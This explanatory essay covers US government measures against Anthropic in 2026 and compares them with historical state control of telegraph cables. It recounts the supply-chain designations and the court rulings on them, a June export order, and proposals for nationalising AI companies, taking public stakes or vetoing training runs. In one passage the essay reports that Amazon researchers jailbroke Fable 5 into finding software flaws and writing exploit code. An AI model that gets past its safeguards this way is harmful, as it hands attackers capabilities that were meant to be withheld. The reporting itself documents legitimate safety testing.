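Such an order would also have raised a free speech question. In 2016 Apple's lawyers argued that forcing the company to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone would be compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before a court ruled on that argument. The Pentagon never issued an order to Anthropic, so the company never had to test these arguments.

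Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since a company essential to national security can hardly be a danger to it. The threats are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that might refuse a task. It could remove that risk by controlling the supplier or by no longer using it. But that fear would have given Hegseth little reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which he did next.

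### Two designations under two laws

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

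Hegseth also said that Anthropic would continue serving his department for up to six months. The company was supposed to keep supplying the Pentagon while the Pentagon's contractors had to avoid it. This was the closest the government came to forcing the company to provide service, although Amodei had already offered to help with a handover.

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that bars a supplier from defence or federal contracts on security grounds. The formal papers, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one is a narrow statute for the defence department and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement.

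| | Defence statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk must come from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Safeguards for the supplier | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available; notice to Congress | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
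| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and become hostile in the press.

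He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI disputes. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

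On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe that Michael thought Amodei's company might sabotage military operations when he was so close to signing a contract with it.

### The August ruling in California

Anthropic filed cases in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under the defence statute while the case continued. According to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then removed the labels and took steps that let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims.

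Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the defence statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system. The company had shown, with uncontradicted evidence, that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. By the summer, government lawyers had backed away from the claim about hidden access and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining claim was that they could not trust Anthropic.

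The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its records did not show what milder measures it had considered. Lin also found nothing in the statute that let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin's main constitutional finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The military had accepted the two limits for two years and praised Claude throughout. Officials began to describe Anthropic as a risk only after the dispute became public, and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" and "ideology" in his announcement. Lin also held that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before imposing such serious penalties. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and it feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

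Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protected Anthropic from punishment, but she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The September ruling in Washington

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 Act gives a supplier 60 days to challenge an exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes a passage in which the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial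 management of the military's AI supply during a conflict.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April decision a victory for military readiness. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, he said the military needed "full access to Anthropic's models" if it built them into sensitive systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked at the 19 May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

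On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The case depended largely on the verbs in the 2018 definition, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean only controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trained its model to refuse certain tasks could be a supply-chain risk without any hostile purpose.

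Anthropic argued again that it had no way to switch off a deployed model. Katsas replied that the company shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This was a fair answer to Lin's point about static models, because a military that wants current AI needs new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. But the Pentagon could test each new version before accepting it, as Lin had noted.

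The majority rejected the company's other objections too. It said the late notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost. It also said the secretary did not have to examine every possible use of Claude to find a milder remedy, and could make "a clean break". The court accepted that Amodei's public advocacy was protected speech, but thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

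Henderson thought verbs like "sabotage" showed that Congress was concerned with deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked, and that Anthropic's replacement would face the same pressure. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products, so the majority's reading could cover a large part of the industry.

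The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the defence statute, which requires an adversary. They conflict on the government's motive. The timing somewhat supports the appeals court, because Hegseth made his threat over the contract terms on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin's view better explains the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, which did nothing to remove Claude from military systems and came with a public attack on the company's opinions. Hegseth may have excluded Claude because of the contract dispute and made the punishment harsher because of Anthropic's speech.

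On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, either with the same panel or with all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

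### The June order on foreign nationals

While the lawsuits continued, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic. In April the company gave selected partners Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems. Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials on 17 April. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

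The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order probably covered staff because US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the measure as a licence requirement, under which Anthropic needed permission before it could provide either model to any foreign person.

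Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

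The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also sells Anthropic's models. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. If ordinary users could do this easily, the public model would offer some of what Anthropic had reserved for Mythos partners. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

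Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying it would comply but disagreed. It argued that the technique was narrow, the flaws were minor, and nobody could make a model completely proof against jailbreaks. It said developers could release almost no new models under the government's standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

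Anthropic then tested its claim that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the harder task, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, blocking foreigners from Fable 5 did little to deny them this ability. The government has published no technical case to compare with Anthropic's, and Zafar complained in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) that the government had never explained its controls.

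### How the order ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the controls, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company said it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, at the price of blocking more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond this one flaw:

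- It would give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and compute for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the end of the licence requirement to these commitments. Anthropic was already doing some of what it promised, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But it made the commitments while its newest public model was offline, so they were "voluntary" only in a loose sense.

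The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" implied a power to license models before release, but the government had not yet settled that issue, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios also found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Apparently it had changed nothing of that kind, since Fable 5 returned to users everywhere. The government was probably concerned about the strength of the safeguards, and nationality gave it a legal way to act quickly.

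Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The supply-chain dispute continued in court, and the Pentagon's own designation still barred the Pentagon from buying the models that the Commerce Department had just approved.

### Users outside the United States

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost both models without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski say the customers' contracts gave them no remedy. American merchants had a similar complaint in 1914, when British censors stopped their telegrams without telling them. The 2026 dispute was much shorter, but in both cases the customers were not part of the dispute. Anthropic's American users also lost access in June 2026, because the company could not separate them from its other users.

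Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that if the best models become important for defending computer networks, a country that depends on foreign models has a security problem, because the state that hosts the developer can withdraw access in days, even from an ally. France and Germany reasoned the same way about British cables after the restrictions at Aden in 1899, and both could invest in national cables of their own.

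Few countries could do the same with AI today. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of building the leading models grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. They recommend that other governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries, pool capacity with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Developers publish the weights of these models, so nobody can easily switch off a copy that a user already has.

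Open-weight models would have been an imperfect substitute for the strongest closed models. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 against a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers could not do, so the gap was probably smaller for them.

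### A request to OpenAI

In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI released it only to a small set of approved customers, described as vetted partners in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI had good reason to agree, having seen what happened to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier.

American cable companies had made a similar choice in 1898, when they promised to obey the Army. A government can achieve a lot through informal requests, because a company that agrees has nothing to challenge in court. Such requests are also harder for outsiders to track than formal orders.

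### How the measures compare with control of the cables

Only the threatened order under the Defense Production Act would have been commandeering. Among the seven forms of control, it most resembles a priority order, but it would have gone further than usual because the Pentagon wanted to change the terms of service as well as be served ahead of other customers.

| Measure in 2026 | Nearest form of cable control | What the company lost | Court review |
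|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order, threatened on 24 February | Priority order | Nothing, because the government did not issue it | None |
| Supply-chain designations of March | None; closest to refusing a landing licence | Military customers | One set aside, one upheld |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None | Private customers | Set aside |
| Export-control directive of 12 June | Landing licence | Two models, for up to 19 days | No ruling |
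| Request to OpenAI in June | None; voluntary compliance | Freedom to sell GPT-5.6 widely at first | None |

The designations do not fit any of the seven forms well, because the government was refusing to be a customer. They resemble the refusal of a landing licence in that the government closed a market it controlled because a company would not accept its conditions. The cable companies rarely faced this threat because Britain and the United States needed their cables in wartime and had few substitutes. Hegseth, by contrast, could tell Anthropic in February that he had other vendors.

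The June directive fits the cable comparison more easily. Like the 1921 law on cable landings, it required a licence for a connection to foreigners, and officials used it to bargain for other things. But a landing licence normally came before the service began, whereas Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the order and said that hundreds of millions of people already had access.

The government's measures affected only who could use Claude and, through the new classifier, some of what Claude would do for them. None gave the government possession of Anthropic's weights or compute. Officials did not run the models or read customers' messages, so the company avoided the censorship that governments usually imposed on cables in wartime.

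The judges in 2026 reviewed more than Learned Hand was willing to in 1919, when he treated the president's own conclusion as enough. Both courts asked whether Anthropic met a definition Congress had written, whether officials had followed the required steps and whether they had acted out of hostility to the company's speech. The appeals court still deferred to Hegseth on how serious the risk was and whether a milder remedy would work. Both courts left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

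Anthropic complied with the June directive within hours and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court had ruled on them. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because Congress has exempted decisions under its main export-control law from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims, but both models would probably have had to stay off during the case.

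## 2024 to 2026: proposals for public ownership and a state-run AI project

The US government's measures against Anthropic in 2026 did not give the government any ownership of the company, its chips or its model weights. Several proposals made since 2024 would go further. Some people expected the state to run AI development as a military project, and others wanted the public to own part or all of the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a law that would let officials stop dangerous training without changing who owns the companies.

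| Proposal | What the state would hold | Who would run development | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Direction of a merged effort, through contracts or a joint venture | Government and company researchers together | War use, then theft and safety |
| Compute monopoly | The supply of advanced chips | Whoever the government let have the chips | War use and safety |
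| Public shares | From 1 to 50 per cent of company stock | The companies, with public votes in some versions | Shared wealth, and in some versions private power |
| Full nationalisation | The companies | The state | Concentrated private power |
| Power to block training | A veto | The companies | Safety |

### The forecast of a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. His main political forecast, in the chapter *IV. The Project*, was that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after.

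He thought the US government would act late and then quickly. A frightening event, such as an AI system hacking vital infrastructure or helping a novice make a biological weapon, would convince officials that they could not leave the technology to start-ups. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government could work with the companies without owning them, through a joint venture or contracts like those it has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

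Aschenbrenner's main reason for a state-run project was military. He expected superintelligence to make existing arsenals obsolete, and thought that elected governments, not company executives, should command such a weapon. He also argued that no private company could protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that competition would push companies to neglect safety, while a government with a secure lead could slow down.

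*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's essay, accepts the essay's technical premises as plausible, including the claim that AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover must follow. The history of cables gives the reply some support. Britain treated its cables as a weapon in 1914 but left them with their owners, because censorship met most of its military needs. But censorship would not address Aschenbrenner's concern about spies, who could steal a copy of an AI model. Cables did not carry this risk, although an enemy could cut or tap them.

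*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. The technical forecasts had done well. For example, electric power had become the main limit on new data centres, and developers had built models that improve their answers by working on them for longer. Most of the political forecasts had not come true. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened its controls on chip exports.

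Berg and Ho report in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that a congressional advisory commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in November 2024. A year later, President Donald Trump used similar language in an order directing the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. But he left the AI companies separate, and private investors backed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres.

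Since Dubach's cut-off date, one of Aschenbrenner's triggers has occurred in a mild form. In June 2026 the government feared that people could use Anthropic's newest public model for hacking, but it responded with a short-lived export order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in March that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. The forecast could still come true by 2028.

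It is also uncertain how much a project would achieve. Berg and Ho estimate that it could bring training compute growth forward by two years. But according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a project that used today's suppliers might end up with Chinese sabotage devices in its data centres, and moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. A government that moved quickly would therefore face some of the security problems that Aschenbrenner wanted it to solve.

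In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One weakness, according to Dubach, is that a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states can guard, while anyone who steals model weights can copy them endlessly. The analogy works better for chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

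### Safety inside a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AI development. She asks how it could reduce the risks if it did, and proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with specialists:

- **Information escalation.** Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. They would also have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
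- **Pause protocols.** Either leaders or technical staff could halt work in an emergency, and each new stage would need evidence that it was safe.
- **Board oversight.** Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse new training runs.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- **A geopolitics division.** Its staff would track rival countries and plan for events such as stolen weights, military threats or a power grab inside the project.
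- **A verification project.** Engineers would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI, possibly with devices built into the chips.
- **An automated research plan.** The board would limit how far AI systems could speed up the work of building their successors.

The emergency channel borrows from CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. CRITIC messages go ahead of all others, as government telegrams did on many subsidised cables.

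The board would be a larger break with American practice. In 1918 Congress let the president alone decide whether taking the cables was necessary, and the courts refused to second-guess him. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board inside the project that could say no to its leaders, and she wants those leaders to stay ready to give up the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely. Giving up would be hard for a government that had started the project to beat China. The board's power would depend on the president's willingness to obey the law that created it.

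### Control through chips

In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the government might get most of the effect of nationalisation without owning any of the companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence orders. It also lets him control the distribution of scarce materials and services, a power he could use to reserve the most advanced chips for a government project. A company such as OpenAI would keep its name, staff and existing weights, but it could not get enough compute to train a better model.

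She notes that experts dispute whether the president could do this in practice, especially without Congress or the courts. A developer that rented its computers might also find it hard to claim compensation, because the government would have taken nothing the developer owned. British cable companies were in a similar position during the First World War, when they still owned their cables but depended on the state for repair ships.

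Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies start with a small public-private project, add money as it succeeds, and later merge the remaining frontier projects into it. Access to advanced chips would be one incentive for governments and companies to join. He thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by technology companies or by a single country.

Both ideas depend on developers continuing to need ever more compute to make better models, an assumption Belfield states explicitly. If developers found much more efficient methods, or learned to train models on chips spread across many sites, controlling the largest data centres would give a government much less control over AI.

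The government might not ration chips in this way. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the government might control AI companies, predicts that Washington will avoid slowing American AI research unless rivals such as China agree to slow down too. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic is a partial counterexample.

### Shares for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in June 2026 that the public own half of each large AI company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that developers had trained their models on the writing, art, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He wanted the public to share the resulting wealth, and to have votes in the companies so that a few billionaires would not decide how AI developed.

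Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June. The press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent, which companies would pay in stock. The bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

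Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the payment depends on the companies keeping their mid-2026 valuations and the fund finding $350 billion a year to pay out. If the companies paid small dividends, or none, the fund would have to sell shares, and the public would gradually lose the votes that Sanders wanted it to have.

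Trump had already said on 5 June that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said this would make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss it. He did not say how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry voting rights. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

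On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading developers to do the same, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had been talking to White House officials for more than a year about donating a stake of 1 to 5 per cent to a public wealth fund.

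At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 per cent stake was worth about $42.6 billion. If the stake paid out 5 per cent a year, as Sanders assumes, each American would receive about $6 a year. If every company covered by his bill gave a 5 per cent stake, each American would receive about $100 a year.

The stake was also politically useful to OpenAI. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes it as a cut that Trump was demanding in return for leaving the companies alone. But if OpenAI had been raising the idea for more than a year, the idea probably did not begin as a response to that summer's pressure.

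Economic liberals objected to every version. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that public and private decisions become hard to tell apart once the government is at once a company's customer, regulator and shareholder. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the state's shares.

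If the Treasury had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI in June 2026, the export order would have hurt Anthropic, a competitor of a company the government partly owned. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that bias, but the government would still profit from being lenient with all of them. The conflict is sharper in Sanders's plan, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down while it receives a yearly payment that depends on AI companies' growth. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, praises the senator's two goals but disagrees with his means.

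Sanders's bill has not become law, and press reports from June and July describe talks about shares in AI developers, not a transfer. The government has meanwhile become a shareholder in many other companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. The first was a 9.9 per cent share of the chipmaker Intel, which the government paid for largely with grants it had already promised the company. Klaassen criticises the government for having no plan to sell these stakes. In 1918, by contrast, Congress wrote an end date into the law before the government took over any private wires.

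### The case for full nationalisation

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the state should take the AI companies without compensating their owners. His premise is that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, so who owns it is a question of sovereignty. He cites an Anthropic researcher who estimates a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

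His second premise is that the owners are unfit to hold such a weapon. They keep building a technology that some of their own staff think could end humanity and that they themselves expect to destroy many office jobs. He suspects that some of the alarming forecasts are meant to raise the companies' value before they sell shares to the public, but he allows that the danger and the fraud may both be real.

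These suspicions conflict. If the forecasts are mostly hype, the state would be seizing overvalued companies, and the comparison with weapons would fail. If they are accurate, changing the owner would not make the technology safe. Ackerman also objects to AI becoming part of the security state, yet nationalisation would put the companies under the government that runs it. His argument also has to assume that voters could control a public AI agency better than they now control the military and the intelligence services.

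The legal route is the weakest part of Ackerman's case. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but the government pays for what it orders under that Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found the statute ambiguous even on the much smaller question of whether the Pentagon could make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The US Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The cable owners who lost everything without payment were German shareholders, whose country had lost a war.

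Others argue for public ownership on economic grounds. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right about how many livelihoods AI will destroy, they can hardly object that it is unfair for the public to take part of their companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalising the two companies only if investors abandon them. They think investors could do so because a new model loses its value within months and free competitors are not far behind. They would turn the research side into national laboratories and run the data centres like water or electricity utilities.

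They would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. That is a serious risk, because they themselves say the companies' value lies in their talented scientists and engineers. Governments don't usually buy companies because they are failing financially, as Britain's private cable merger of 1929 shows.

### The case against it

Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats full ownership and small equity stakes as versions of the same mistake, because both assume that AI is too important to leave to competing companies. He and Ackerman are both concerned mainly with concentrated power, but Thierer worries about the government's power.

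Thierer's central premise is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. In a market, many firms can try different ideas and see which succeed, but a state owner would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. Albert Burleson's year in charge of the American wires supports this argument, since he used his control mainly to merge competitors. The British evidence is less clear, because a private company, Marconi, developed short-wave radio but the state paid to put it into service.

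He also claims that the history of state control over communications shows a danger to free speech. The danger is real, but the wartime censorship of the cables suggests that private ownership offers little protection against it. A government could find out what people typed into a chatbot without owning the developer.

Thierer would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Taxes could spread the wealth but would give the public no vote in the companies. General rules would do less about Aschenbrenner's concern that a foreign intelligence service could steal a model before its release.

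### A power to block training

Amodei's proposal lies between Thierer's general rules and state ownership. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A developer that made a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan addresses safety and leaves the companies' owners with all their shares and profits.

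Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies were seeking rules that would suit them. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown. Their support is consistent with the charge, but also with worry among the people closest to the technology. Whether the law protected the largest companies would depend on details such as whether it covered only the most expensive training runs, which few newcomers could afford in any case.

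Other critics thought Anthropic was asking for too little. In October Politico had published a draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. According to Ackerman, it would let regulators block a model's release only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal. But safety advocates also called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws.

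Amodei's November plan would cover training as well as release. This matters because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a developer's staff can misuse a model, or a thief can steal it, before its release. To enforce such a law, officials would have to know who was training which models. Belfield suggests that large data centres report how their chips are used and that inspectors check the reports.

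Officials would also have to judge a model before it existed. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a system can do only after training it, which is why regulators have used the amount of compute as a rough guide to danger. A court could hardly find an imminent catastrophe on that evidence, so a law that required such a finding would rarely stop a training run. The 1921 cable law set a much lower bar, since the president could refuse a landing licence on national security grounds before anyone had laid the cable.

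## What taking over compute or a model would involve, compared with a cable

Amodei's proposed veto on training would let AI companies keep everything they own. A government that wanted to run an AI system itself, or make a company run it differently, would first have to decide which part to take. With cables, governments usually took the landing station, where clerks wrote out every message on paper, but no single place in an AI system gives an official as much control.

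### The largest sites and their owners

Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the size of data centres, measured by IT power, the electricity a site can supply to its computing hardware. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts three sites at the top in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

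| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |

Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true ranking could be different. The ranking will also change soon. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the size of New Carlisle today.

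Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI, a competitor, and owns none of the machines it uses at New Carlisle. A government would therefore have to deal with Amazon to get the New Carlisle machines and with Anthropic to get the model. President Wilson's 1918 proclamation avoided a similar problem by covering any cable that an American company operated, whoever owned it.

### What a state could hold

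| Part of an AI system | Nearest part of a cable system | Could a state hold it like a landing station? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Landing station | Yes, on its own territory |
| Power | Station batteries | Yes, by cutting it off |
| Chips | Instruments and cable | Yes, but they soon fall behind |
| Weights | None | It could take a copy, but might not have the only one |
| Software | Operating procedures | Yes, but it would need people who understand it |
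| Staff | Clerks, electricians, ships' crews | No |
| Customers | Merchants, newspapers, diplomats | It could read and restrict their requests while they stayed |

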